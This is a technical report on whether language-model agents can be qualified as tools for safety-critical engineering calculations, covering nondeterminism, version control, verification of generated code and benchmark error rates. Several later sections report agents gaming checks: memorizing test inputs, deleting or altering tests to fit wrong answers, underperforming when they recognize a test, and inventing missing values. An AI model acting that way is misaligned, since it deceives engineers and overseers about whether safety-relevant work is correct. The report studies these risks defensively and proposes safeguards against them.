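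## Specification, repeatability and version control in language models

Tool qualification assumes that a company can state what a tool should do, that the tool gives the same output for the same input, and that the tool in use is the one the company tested. Conventional tools such as compilers mostly meet these conditions, but language models meet none of them by default. Engineers can make a model repeatable and keep its version fixed, though doing so has drawbacks. They have no comparable remedy for an incomplete specification.

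### Requirements for a pressure-limit agent

Under the FAA's *Order 8110.49* (2003), written for staff who approve airborne software under DO-178B, a tool's operational requirements should describe its functions and environment. If the tool could put errors into the software, the requirements should also state how it responds to abnormal conditions, and the company has to test that response. The table is an attempt at such requirements for an agent that "computes allowable pressures for vessels".

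| Requirement | How a tester could judge it |
|---|---|
| Accept only cylindrical shells under internal pressure, with walls no thicker than half the inner radius | Submit vessels inside and outside the range |
| Use the edition of the pressure-vessel code that the request names, and stop if it names none | Compare the report with that edition |
| Give the pressure in MPa, with S, E, t and R and the document that each came from | Check the format with a short program |
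| Match the formula to within 0.01 MPa for the inputs in the report | Recalculate |
| Stop if the weld record is missing | Remove the record and run the agent |
| Use the E that the vessel's construction and inspection justify | Have an engineer read the records of each test vessel |
| Interpret any drawing or data sheet correctly | No general test exists |
| Do what the engineer's request means | No general test exists, and two engineers may disagree |

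An agent that reports 2.46 MPa with E = 1.0 can meet every requirement listed before the one on E, because it names its sources, applies the right formula and multiplies correctly. Only the requirement on E rules out the error, and a tester can apply it only to vessels for which someone has already worked out the correct value.

The company could tighten that requirement with a table that gives E for each weld type and level of inspection. But the agent would still have to work out the weld type from documents that vary in ways nobody can list in advance.

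Tan separates a requirement from its formalization, which is the requirement rewritten as a condition that a program can check. The requirement itself may not be computable, and competent experts may disagree about whether a result meets it. A company can approve a formalization, but that does not prove it captures everything the requirement means. For example, "E must equal the value in the weld record" is easy to check, but it gives the wrong answer if a later repair changed the weld and nobody updated the record.

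As Pothon explains, a code generator's requirements define every rule for translating the input into source code, so reviewers can check the rules and testers can check that the program follows them. An agent, by contrast, has no written rule for getting from a folder of documents to E.

### Why learned weights have no trail back to requirements

In a conventional calculator, a reviewer can trace the requirement "use a lower E for welded shells" to the line of code that implements it, and trace each line back to a requirement. According to Pothon, DO-330 requires developers to identify any function that does not come from a higher-level requirement and ensure it does not affect the outputs the user expects.

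A language model's weights, the numbers set during training, have no such trail. During the main stage of training, software repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct next token more probable. No step starts from a requirement about welds. The model's handling of E comes from whatever textbooks, data sheets and forum posts were in the training text, and the same weights also contribute to answers on unrelated subjects.

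Researchers may find parts of a model that respond to welds. That would describe what training produced, but would not show that anyone had specified or reviewed the behaviour beforehand. The company therefore can't show that the model has no unintended functions. It also can't trace requirements to weights to decide which tests to repeat after the weights change.

### Why the same request gives different answers

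A language model's output varies partly by design, because the software around the model normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely one, which in theory makes the output repeatable.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows that setting a language model's temperature to zero does not guarantee identical answers to the same request. The company sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight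 that he was born in "New York City". The answers diverged further after that.

Rounding can lead a language model to produce different outputs from the same input. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. A language model performs many such additions for each token. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in these sums can change which one ranks higher, and every later token depends on that choice.

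Thinking Machines Lab found that a language model can answer the same request differently mainly because of changes in the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Other users' traffic can therefore change the answer to an engineer's request. Many engineers had blamed the parallel processors in graphics chips (GPUs) for finishing their work in an unpredictable order, but a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result.

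The remedy is to make the model's basic operations add numbers in the same order for every batch size, a property called batch invariance. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical.

### What repeatability costs

Fixing the order of addition prevents the software from choosing the fastest method for each batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with its improved deterministic version. Later measurements vary with the model, the hardware and the load:

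- LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a serving program called SGLang.
- *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which one request that needed repeatable output cut the speed of its whole batch by 56%.
- Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, measured losses of up to 74% with batch-invariant operations. Their alternative processes each prompt alone and then pads every batch to a fixed size, which raised throughput by 15% to 324% over the batch-invariant method.

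These losses matter to a company that serves millions of users, but a design office that needs a few hundred pressure limits could easily accept them.

However, Zhao and colleagues do not guarantee the same output on different hardware, with a different number format or after an update to the underlying software. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and another serving program, vLLM. On one small model, Gemma3-4B, both produced different internal scores when the researchers varied the batch or the way the server divided and reused its work, though such differences do not always change the text. The researchers then built a server with a machine-checked proof that these variations leave the scores unchanged, and it passed all 5,488 of their comparisons.

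A company can use these methods only if it or its supplier controls the server. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested hosted models as customers receive them. The task resembles reading weld records. The model receives a requirement and documents about a blood glucose meter, and reports whether the documents satisfy the requirement, with quotations as evidence. Suzuki sent 70 such requests five times a day for two days to 14 commercial services, each a particular model accessed through a particular supplier.

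Every service varied its output across runs on at least one request, and 12 changed at least one verdict. Eight did not accept a temperature of zero. One requirement called for at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level on each meter. One run quoted a study with ten meters and answered "Satisfied". Another quoted a different study in the same document, with two measurements per meter, and answered "Not satisfied". An agent could similarly take E from the wrong part of a vessel's file.

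Suzuki also ran an open model, Gemma 4 31B, on a single GPU with batch invariance. All 700 outputs over two days matched exactly. When eight senders submitted requests at once, batch invariance made the run take 18% longer. Without it, the output varied on 58 of the 70 requests, and the verdict varied on five. The study did not test whether the answers were correct.

### What aviation means by a deterministic tool

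DO-178B allowed companies to qualify only deterministic tools. This rule is usually read to mean that the same apparent input must always give exactly the same output, a reading the FAA's 2003 order calls "often too restrictive". Under the order's broader reading, a tool counts as deterministic if the company can show that "all possible variations of the output from some given input are correct". The order gives the example of a drawing tool that stores its entries in a sequence the user can't control. The files differ from run to run, but the company can still show that each one is correct.

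An agent that words its report differently each time could fit the broader reading if it always gives 2.09 MPa, but not if it sometimes gives 2.46 MPa. The FAA also excludes from the broader reading any tool that affects the final executable software on the aircraft. Such tools must meet the strict reading, and they would probably include an agent that writes its figure straight into the controller's software.

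The current position on determinism is less clear. The FAA's order interprets DO-178B, and the order's successor, *Order 8110.49A* (2018), also lists DO-178C and DO-330 among its references. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) shows that DO-178C reorganized the section on tools, but it does not cover DO-330. A company should therefore check the wording on determinism in both DO-178C and DO-330 before relying on either reading. The older rule also remains relevant because EASA, under certain conditions, lets companies with established DO-178B processes, including those for tool qualification, keep using them for new software.

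### Repeatable and still wrong

If the company installs a fixed model with batch invariance, and the model reads a particular style of data sheet as describing a seamless shell, it will use E = 1.0 and report 2.46 MPa every time it gets the same file. Qin and colleagues state that their definition of determinism does not cover correctness.

Repeatability can hide an error. If a variable agent gives 2.09 MPa in nine runs and 2.46 MPa in the tenth, anyone who runs it repeatedly can notice the disagreement. A repeatable agent with the wrong E gives the same wrong result every time, so rerunning it does not reveal the error. But engineers can reproduce that error exactly, investigate it and confirm that a correction works.

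The guarantee also holds only for identical text. An engineer might ask for "the maximum allowable pressure of vessel V-12" one day and "the pressure rating of the V-12 cylinder" the next. The requests mean the same thing, but "cylinder" could make the model more likely to treat the shell as seamless, because many gas cylinders are seamless. This hypothetical example fits Otten and colleagues' warning about sensitivity to wording. In the Feynman test, rounding differences alone changed the answer, and changing a word usually alters the model's probabilities far more than rounding does.

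A company can reduce this risk with a form that fixes the wording of the request and lets the engineer enter only the vessel number. Testers can also word the request for each vessel in several ways and require the same E every time. Neither measure controls the wording of the vessel's documents, which come from many fabricators.

### When the model changes

In its 2003 order, the FAA expects companies to keep qualified tools under configuration management, meaning they control and record versions and changes. If a tool changes, the company must analyse how the change could affect the product and other tools.

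A hosted model can change without notice, and Suzuki found a possible example in a Gemini model accessed through both of Google's services. The model gave the same verdict in all five runs of each request on a given day. But the verdict changed overnight on one request through one service and on two through the other, while the model's name stayed the same. The cause may have been in the servers rather than the model, but a customer can't easily tell. A company that validated the model's verdicts in a single day would have considered them stable.

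A model's name is not enough to identify a tool. Suzuki sent identical requests to the same version of Claude Haiku 4.5 through two suppliers. Within a day, the output varied on 31 of 70 requests through one supplier and on only two through the other.

A supplier can also withdraw a model, usually after releasing newer ones. An aircraft company must be able to reproduce an analysis for decades, so even a contract that guarantees access for several years would not be enough.

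Open weights solve much of this problem. The company can download the model, store the file and confirm years later that it is unchanged. But it also has to preserve the hardware, software and settings used to run the model. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of GPUs can change responses, especially in models that write out long reasoning. Suzuki found that the GPU model and the serving program's scheduling settings affected outputs. Without batch invariance, the software that read scanned pages also produced different text for 13 of 42 documents. The text an agent reads from scanned weld records could vary in the same way.

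According to Pothon, DO-330 lets a user assess a change without the tool's developer if it affects only the tool's operating environment, as a workstation upgrade does. This concession is less useful for language models because a new GPU may change the answers even if the weights stay the same, so the company would have to rerun its tests.

### The cost of requalifying after each change

A change to a conventional tool often affects only a few functions, and the company can concentrate its tests on those. Retraining a language model can change any of its behaviour, so the company would have to repeat the whole test set. Suppose the set contains 300 vessels, which may not be enough, and the testers submit each one in three wordings. That takes 900 runs if the model's output is repeatable, or 4,500 if it varies and the testers run each request five times.

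Computers can do these runs cheaply and compare each E with the known answer, but people still have to investigate the failures, update the documents and persuade the assessor. Slotosch and colleagues assumed ten days to qualify a conventional automotive tool. At that rate, requalifying after four model updates a year would take 40 working days, and an agent would probably need more. The company may also need new test vessels if the supplier could have trained the model on the old ones.

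Repeatability is most useful in practice when a system is updated. Suzuki points out that if a system's output varies, a single difference after an update may be ordinary variation, and the company can only find out by running the system repeatedly. With a repeatable system, the company can list exactly which answers an update changed and have engineers examine those.

Many companies would therefore prefer to freeze one version for years. They would keep its known errors and miss later improvements, as companies already do with qualified compilers.

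### Whether these problems bar qualification

The argument for a complete ban is that people can use a tool's output unchecked only if they have good reason to believe the tool will handle untested inputs correctly. Engineers normally get that confidence from a full specification and a design they can trace to it, and a language model has neither. The FAA's broader reading of determinism doesn't help, because it requires showing that every possible output is correct, and the company can't show that for an agent that reads any document. On this view, good results on past vessels give no added assurance that the agent will handle the next unusual weld record correctly.

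The opposing view is that a company qualifies a model only for a stated use. The company could keep the limits suggested earlier for nuclear dedication (one type of vessel, one weld form and a stored model), add a fixed wording for requests and a list of three permitted values of E, and require the agent to stop in all other cases. The engineers the agent replaces are not perfectly repeatable either, and untraceable weights would not automatically exclude it at TQL-5 or from nuclear dedication, since neither requires design data.

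Research on software testing gives this view some support. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) describes three runs of the same task with GPT-5, whose temperature users can't set. The test cases could differ between runs, but the success rate stayed close to 96%. Each run may still have had different failures, and a 96% success rate would be far too low for pressure limits that nobody checks.

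The argument for allowing a narrow use is stronger than the argument against it where the rules accept tests of the finished tool. It fails at TQL-1, which requires design evidence that a model's developer can't produce. Variable output is a poor reason for a general ban, since engineers can largely remove the variation. A company that holds the weights can also control the version. Specifying what the tool must do remains the main obstacle, and this becomes easier only as the permitted documents become more uniform.

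But tightly restricting an agent removes much of the reason to use one. If every weld record uses the same form, a short conventional program can read the weld type and look up E. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) recommends checking whether ordinary code would be enough before giving a step to a model. If it would, the model could still write that code.

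## What has to be qualified when an agent writes programs and runs solvers

Engineers know how to examine a short program that a model writes. But an agent that sets a pressure limit also takes many other steps, and most of these have no equivalent in the tools that companies qualify today.

### Where the tool begins and ends

For the vessel, the agent reads the documents, chooses a method, sets the inputs, writes a script or builds a model for a finite-element solver, runs it, reads the output and writes a report. The table assumes that the company has validated the solver for this kind of vessel.

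| Step | Possible error | Evidence the company already has |
|---|---|---|
| Read the documents | Takes the weld type from an outdated drawing | None |
| Choose a method | Applies the cylinder formula to a cone | None; the pressure-vessel code supplies the rules but not the choice |
| Set the inputs | Uses E = 1.0 for a welded shell | None |
| Write the script or solver model | Fixes an edge that can really rotate | None for new work, though the company may have verified the libraries it uses |
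| Run the solver | Solves the equations wrongly | The solver's validation |
| Read the output | Reports an average stress instead of the peak | None, unless a verified program extracts the figure |
| Write the report | Misquotes the result | None |

The solver's validation covers only one of the seven rows, and that one only within limits. In EPRI's example, a company that had accepted ANSYS still had to evaluate a new method of applying earthquake loads. An agent can select an untested option like that without anyone noticing, so the company needs a way to check the agent's solver settings against the range it has accepted.

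The company could treat the whole chain, from the folder of documents to the finished report, as one tool. It would then need a specification for how the tool reads any document an engineer might supply. The tool could also change during a task, because an agent with permission to install a software library can create a version the company never tested.

Drawing smaller boundaries around the tools works better. The agent could list the inputs with the source of each, and an engineer could check the list against the weld records. A frozen script could then calculate the limit, and a few lines of ordinary code could copy it into the report. The tool-chain analysis by Slotosch and colleagues suits this arrangement because it already follows the files that pass between tools. The hand-overs are the weak points. Tan makes the guarantee for each step conditional on valid inputs, because a check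 that processes the wrong values correctly provides no evidence about the physical structure.

### Why a validated solver does not validate the analysis

Tan separates four things that engineers can easily confuse when they rely on an established analysis program:

1. Solver correctness: the program computes what its specification says, such as the solution of a set of equations to a stated tolerance.
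2. Validation evidence: benchmarks, comparisons with theory or experiments, and a history of use that support the claim of correctness.
3. Formal qualification: a recorded qualification under a standard such as DO-330, which exists only if somebody has carried it out.
4. Adequacy of the engineering model: the supports, simplifications, mesh and type of analysis suit the question.

Suppose the vessel has an inspection opening with a flat round cover, 100 mm in radius and 12 mm thick, and the agent analyses it at 2.09 MPa. If the agent clamps the edge so that it can't rotate, standard plate theory gives a peak stress of about 109 MPa. If the edge can rotate freely, the peak is about 180 MPa. A real bolted cover lies between the two. The solver can give the right answer for either model, but neither its benchmarks nor a qualification certificate would show which model fits this cover, because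 that depends on how the bolts and gasket hold it.

A coarse mesh causes a different error. A finite-element program divides the vessel into small pieces and can miss stresses that change sharply within one piece. Around a small round hole in the shell, the stress rises to about 2.5 times its value in the plain wall, from 116 to 290 MPa, but falls off quickly with distance. If the pieces beside the hole are as wide as the hole's radius and the agent reads the stress at their centres, even an exact solution at those points gives only about 172 MPa. If operators fill and empty the vessel thousands of times, this low reading could hide a fatigue problem.

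Engineers normally look for this error by repeating the analysis with a finer mesh until the answer stops changing. This test would not reveal the wrong support, because the clamped model of the cover converges to 109 MPa as the mesh is refined. Tan therefore treats the mesh, the simplifications and the boundary conditions (the supports and loads at the model's edges) as separate pieces of work, each with its own evidence.

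### Verifying a generated program

Once engineers have verified and frozen a generated program, the agent's sensitivity to wording and the supplier's model updates no longer matter, because they can't change a stored file. An agent might write this Python function for the vessel:

```python
def allowable_pressure(S, E, t, R):
    """Return pressure in MPa. S in MPa; t and R in mm."""
    if not (S > 0 and t > 0 and R > 0):
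        raise ValueError("S, t and R must be positive")
    if E not in (0.70, 0.85, 1.00):
        raise ValueError("E must be 0.70, 0.85 or 1.00")
    if t > R / 2:
        raise ValueError("wall too thick for this formula")
    return S * E * t / (R + 0.6 * t)
```

Testers can start with hand calculations. The example vessel should give 2.09 MPa, but it is a poor test of the 0.6t term, which changes the answer by only about 1%. A thick vessel with S = 100 MPa, E = 1, t = 100 mm and R = 440 mm is a better test. The denominator is then 500 mm and the correct answer is 20 MPa, while a script that omits the term would give 22.7 MPa.

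The formula's limits on wall thickness and pressure coincide, because t = R/2 gives P = 0.5SE/1.3 = 0.385SE. The single check on wall thickness therefore covers both. Tests should include a wall thickness exactly at the limit, one just above it, and zero and negative inputs.

Tests with the wrong units show that the function misses one kind of error. The result depends only on the ratio of t to R, so entering both in metres does no harm. If a user enters the wall in millimetres and the radius in metres, the wall appears too thick and the function stops. If the user enters the allowable stress in pounds per square inch, 20,015 instead of 138, the function returns 303, and the user will take that for megapascals. The engineers should add an upper limit for S that suits the steels on the site.

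The tests must include welded vessels to expose a wrong joint efficiency, because a function that ignored its E input and always used 1.0 would pass every seamless case. With E set to 0.70, 0.85 and 1.00, a correct function should return 1.72, 2.09 and 2.46 MPa for the example vessel, but the faulty one would return 2.46 MPa all three times.

None of these tests would catch a user who enters E = 1.0 for a welded shell. The script could instead ask for the weld type and the extent of inspection, and look up E in a table that an engineer has checked against the design code. The user could still misread the weld record, but would no longer have to know which E applies.

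Engineers can also check the tests by planting faults in the script. They might delete E from the formula, change 0.6 to 0.4 or remove the check on wall thickness, and at least one test should fail each time. This technique is called mutation analysis, and *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) includes it in a scheme for verifying software that agents write.

If people rely on the script's results without verifying each one, the standards would probably treat it as follows.

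| Rules | Class of the script | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-330 | TQL-1 if its results enter level A software | Requirements, design, reviews and measured test coverage |
| ISO 26262 | TCL3 if no later step is likely to catch a wrong limit | Validation, at ASIL C or D |
| IEC 61508 and EN 50716 | T3 | Documented behaviour and evidence that the script conforms to it |
| NQA-1 | Design program that the company verifies in advance | Tests across the input ranges and comparison with hand calculations |

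An agent supplying unverified limits would get the same classes. But a company can produce the evidence for ten lines of code, even at TQL-1, where the evidence must also cover the software that runs the script. The agent's errors matter only if they go undetected in verification. Under ISO 26262, a thorough verification would therefore support a high error-detection rating for the agent and put it at TCL1.

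### When the same model writes the tests

A company might save time by having the agent write the tests as well. If the model has wrongly assumed that E is 1.0, it may write a test that expects 2.46 MPa, and the script will pass.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect with five models on general programming tasks. They collected faulty programs that the models had written and asked the same models for tests. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a new conversation, from the task description alone, detected 25%. Both figures are low partly because the researchers excluded faults that were easy to find. The tests from the shared conversation still ran more than 95% of the lines of code on average, so high coverage would have been falsely reassuring.

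The weak point of model-written tests seems to be the expected answers rather than the choice of inputs. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that such tests detected at most about 30% of faults, even when the model received both the specification and inputs that triggered the fault. For the vessel script, the model can propose test cases and an engineer can work out the right answers by hand, which takes little work.

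Sion and April found a milder problem with a stronger model. Their builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote correct programs for three small services, but its tests did not check some of the behaviour it had implemented correctly. When the researchers planted 46 faults, the builder's own tests detected 85.1% of them on average over five runs. A second copy of the model, which started from the specification without the builder's conversation, detected 95.4%. For a frozen script, such gaps become dangerous when somebody later edits the script and relies on the old tests.

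Model-written tests can also catch more faults than human-written ones. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), they detected 69% of 29 real faults in Python programs, compared with 17.2% for the existing human-written tests. A company should keep such tests, but it shouldn't accept a script just because the script passes tests written by its own author.

### Errors in model-written safety code

In *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, Uddin (2026) had three small, older models write 450 scripts for construction safety calculations. Of the 384 that ran, 45.3% contained wrong safety logic. One script compared the weight of two workers, 360 pounds, with a plank strength of 500 pounds and classified the scaffold as safe. US rules require the plank to support four times the intended load, or 1,440 pounds. As in the vessel example, the script did the arithmetic correctly but omitted the safety factor.

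Another script correctly rejected a guardrail, but only by luck. It invented a rail strength of 500 newtons and a 70 kg worker, compared the strength with the worker's weight, and never checked whether the rail met the required 890 newtons. With a 50 kg worker, it would have approved the same rail. A tester who tried only the 70 kg case would have seen the correct result.

The 45.3% figure is weak evidence of how current agents perform with complete instructions. Another model wrote the requests in the style of site staff, often without the necessary values, and a model also did most of the grading. The types of error are more useful, because engineers can design tests for them. They could also test for absent input checks, such as the missing upper limit on S. Only 16% of Uddin's scripts had any error handling, and Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, found in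 a study of 86,726 faulty code samples that generated code often omits basic input validation.

Results from automotive software are mixed. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) describes preliminary experiments in which verification software confirmed the functional behaviour of engineers' code for one module, but not of the model-written versions. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) compares generated code with 822 production functions from the supplier AUMOVIO. For the C functions, code from the best model setup had 1.22 violations of coding patterns per function, compared with 2.45 for the engineers' code.

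The checker that Zinovyeva and colleagues used gave better scores to code that tested every input inside every function. Engineers often leave out such a test because another part of the program already guarantees the condition, but the checker couldn't detect that guarantee. The study also did not test whether the generated functions worked, and it does not conclude that the generated code was safer. A model can improve its score on a check without improving the property the check is supposed to measure.

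### When the tool can act on its own check

Tool qualification assumes that a faulty tool's errors, such as a compiler's, are unrelated to the tests, so a large and varied set of tests should reveal many of those errors. This assumption is weaker for agents, because developers train them partly by rewarding work that passes automatic tests. As Sion and April point out, far more programs pass a given set of tests than meet the specification behind it, so training can reinforce ways of passing that don't involve doing the task.

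A script could pass a test on the example vessel by returning 2.09 whenever it receives that vessel's four inputs. Sion and April cite experiments in which coding agents wrote programs that memorized test inputs, deleted tests, or redefined basic operations in order to pass. They found none of this in their own study, where all 15 of the builder's final programs also passed tests the builder had never seen.

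Developers also have to consider whether a model behaves differently during a test. Google's 2026 report on one of its language models, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, has a section on evaluation awareness (a model recognizing that it is being tested) and deliberate underperformance. Qualification tests are useful only if a tool behaves the same way in testing as in use, so test vessels should look like ordinary work.

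If an agent can't find the weld record and a form requires a value for E, it may supply a plausible one. This is more likely than an agent trying to make a vessel fail.

Repeated attempts make any weakness in a check more serious, even if the agent isn't deliberately exploiting it. In Kirchner and Knoll's *Generating Automotive Code* (2025), a small model needed 16.3 attempts on average to write cruise-control code that passed all the checks and unit tests. Suppose a check misses 5% of wrong answers and an agent keeps submitting new wrong ones. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 14% after three attempts and 56% after 16. Companies should therefore limit the number of attempts in advance, as Tan did by allowing three in the wing-spar study.

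Restricted permissions prevent some of these problems. The agent for the vessel needs to read the weld records and write to a working folder, but not to change the records, install libraries, use the internet or write to the controller's data. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so engineers can specify and test them in the usual way.

The agent also should not be able to edit or skip the checks. Zinovyeva and colleagues gave developers their own button to run the verification tool, arguing that "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check". Hiding the tests from the agent also helps. Sion and April's verifier gives the builder the input that caused a failure but not the test code, and Kirchner and Knoll withhold the details of failed unit tests. The agent then has less information for repairing real errors, but it can't easily tailor the script to the tests.

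Complete records let an assessor see how a result came about. Zinovyeva and colleagues recommend logging the prompts, the context, the model's identity and the reports from checking programs. For an agent, the company should also log every command and every failed attempt, because an assessor who sees only the final script can't tell how many attempts it took to pass.

The software that runs the checks needs verification as well. Sion and April discovered that their test runner had called every test without its arguments, which accounted for 282 of the 323 tests they had counted as invalid. They noticed only because a builder agent had rejected the resulting error reports. This fault made good tests fail, so somebody was likely to notice it eventually. A fault that made bad scripts pass would be much harder to catch. However, a test runner is conventional software, and a company can classify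 and qualify it under the existing rules.

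## What testing can show about an agent's error rate

Engineers can test an agent without fully specifying it, as long as they know the right answer to every test. Researchers published several such tests of engineering calculations in 2025 and 2026. The best systems got most answers right but still got at least a few per cent wrong.

### Finite-element programs

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) asked 15 models to write finite-element programs for 17 tasks, including thin plates in bending, metal that deforms permanently and structures that vibrate. Each model tried every task five times. A program passed only if its output agreed with a reference program's on all the test inputs. When the models had to answer in a single response, without running any code, Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 87.1% of its programs correct. The tasks varied widely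 in difficulty. On one mesh-generation task, 14 of the 15 models succeeded every time, but on a task involving a special plate element, the models wrote only four correct programs in 75 attempts.

Hamdi and colleagues then let six of the models run and revise their code. In one setup, Claude Opus 5 had an estimated 96.5% chance of writing at least one correct program in three attempts, but only a 77.1% chance of getting all three right. The lower figure matters more to an engineer who doesn't know the answer and can't tell which attempt is correct. The gap can be much wider. If a model gets three of five attempts right, there are ten ways to pick three of the five. All ten include a correct program, but only one consists entirely of correct programs, so the estimates are 100% and 10%.

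The best results came from pairing GPT-6 Astra, which wrote the programs, with Claude Fable 5.1, which tested them without seeing the source code. The pair got 79 of 85 right.

The study also examined 249 wrong programs that agents had submitted as finished. In 73.1% of them, the agent's own tests left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs. One agent tested its program only on a perfect cube, and the program then failed on a distorted mesh. Another agent's test accepted errors larger than the displacement it was calculating, so an answer of zero would have passed. In 12% of cases, the agent changed a test, or its interpretation of the result, to fit a wrong answer. Language models sorted the cases, so these percentages are approximate.

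Models have improved quickly at this kind of work. The first version of the benchmark, *FEM-Bench* (2025), showed that models at the time could reproduce many basic routines but struggled with buckling and large deformations. Both models in the best pair already have successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which may well do better.

### Complete analyses

Agents do worse when they have to set up and run a whole analysis, and many of their failed analyses appear successful. In *EasyFoam*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 difficult problems in OpenFOAM, an open-source program for simulating fluid flow. Their own agent completed 72 of the simulations, and 62 were numerically sound. Only seven gave acceptable values for the required quantities, and six passed every check. Three other agents completed between 8 and 27 simulations, none of which passed every check. All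 four agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap model. A version of it came last among the 15 models that Hamdi and colleagues compared, so these results probably understate what the strongest models can do.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, found a similar gap in 30 simulations of wind around buildings. An agent earned the equivalent of full marks for files and records on 28 tasks, but credit for its numbers on only six when a separate program recalculated them from the raw output. Adding automatic checks while the agent worked raised the second count to 17.

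In structural engineering, agents did much better with specialized instructions and checks. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 50 standard problems on frames, beams and trusses, three times each. With general instructions, the agents produced a structural model in 87.0% of attempts but completed the whole task correctly in only 22.0%. With specialized instructions and checks for each type of structure, they succeeded in 82.9%.

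The success rate was 53.2% in a separate set of tasks, where the agents had to work from images or drawing files. They usually recognized the type of structure, but often failed to build a model with the right connections, supports and loads. *VFEAgent* (2026) reports a similar weakness, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scoring about 0.5 out of 1 at identifying supports and loads. In the earlier example, a wrong support changed the stress in the vessel's cover from 180 to 109 MPa. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones from both studies.

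There is less evidence for nuclear work. *NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026) contains about 1,240 questions on nuclear engineering. Models generally did well on facts and less well on quantitative reasoning. Answering such questions is a different task from producing a design calculation, so the results are weak evidence of whether an agent could calculate a limit for a reactor.

### Right once and right every time

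Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured consistency on questions that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions and put each question to 18 models six times. The five best models got 96% to 98% of individual answers right, but their chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly four times each averaged 86%.

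The table compares single attempts with repeated ones in three of the studies. The last column shows whether each model was still the latest version in early December 2026.

| Test | System | Right in one attempt | Right every time | Latest version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-element programs (Hamdi and colleagues) | Claude Fable 5.1 alone | 87.1% | 79.4% (3 attempts) | No |
| Finite-element programs | GPT-6 Astra, with Claude Fable 5.1 as tester | 92.9% | 88.8% (3 attempts) | No |
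| Standard structural problems (Qin and colleagues) | GLM-5.2 | 97.3% | 92.0% (3 attempts) | No |
| Structures from images and drawings | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 56.0% (3 attempts) | No |
| Easy questions (Kelly and colleagues) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% (16 answers) | Yes |
| Easy questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% (16 answers) | Yes |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on the easy questions had been random, its chance of answering a question correctly all 16 times would have been 0.978^16, or about 70%. It was actually 92.4%, because the model tended to get the same few questions wrong every time. Asking an agent about one vessel 16 times therefore reveals much less about its error rate than asking it about 16 vessels.

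The exam probably overstates the error rate in ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had caused at least one model to fail. The models also had no tools, and about three-quarters of their wrong answers came from misreading images. But an agent that works from scanned weld records also has to read images. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or missed a changed detail in a puzzle and solved the familiar version. An agent could similarly treat an unusual vessel as a standard one.

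### How many correct results support a given error rate

Suppose a company tests an agent on k vessels and every limit is right. If the agent's true error rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)^k

The company wants to rule out error rates that would make a perfect score unlikely. It chooses a small probability δ, usually 5%, and finds the value of p for which (1 − p)^k equals δ:

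p = 1 − δ^(1/k)

If an agent passes all k tests, the company can state with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 1 − δ^(1/k), where δ = 0.05. This bound is roughly 3/k. An agent with a higher error rate would pass all k tests less than 5% of the time. Tan gives the number of tests needed to show error rates of at most 1% and 0.1%, and the same formula gives the number for other rates.

| Correct results without a failure | Upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence |
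|---|---|
| 17 | 16% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

An agent with a perfect score on 17 tasks, the number Hamdi and colleagues used, could still have an error rate as high as 16% on similar tasks. A regulator can also use the formula to choose the number of test vessels, which is 300 if an error rate of 1% is acceptable and 3,000 if the limit is 0.1%.

One failure makes the test longer. The company then has to count the chance of exactly one error as well as the chance of none, and solve

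(1 − p)^k + kp(1 − p)^(k−1) = δ

For an error rate of 1%, this raises the number of tests from 299 to 473. The company should decide in advance how many failures it will allow, because extending the test after a failure makes an agent with too high an error rate more likely to pass.

Good agents can also fail the test. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, half of a 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 vessels without an error. To have a 95% chance, an agent would need an error rate of about 1 in 5,800.

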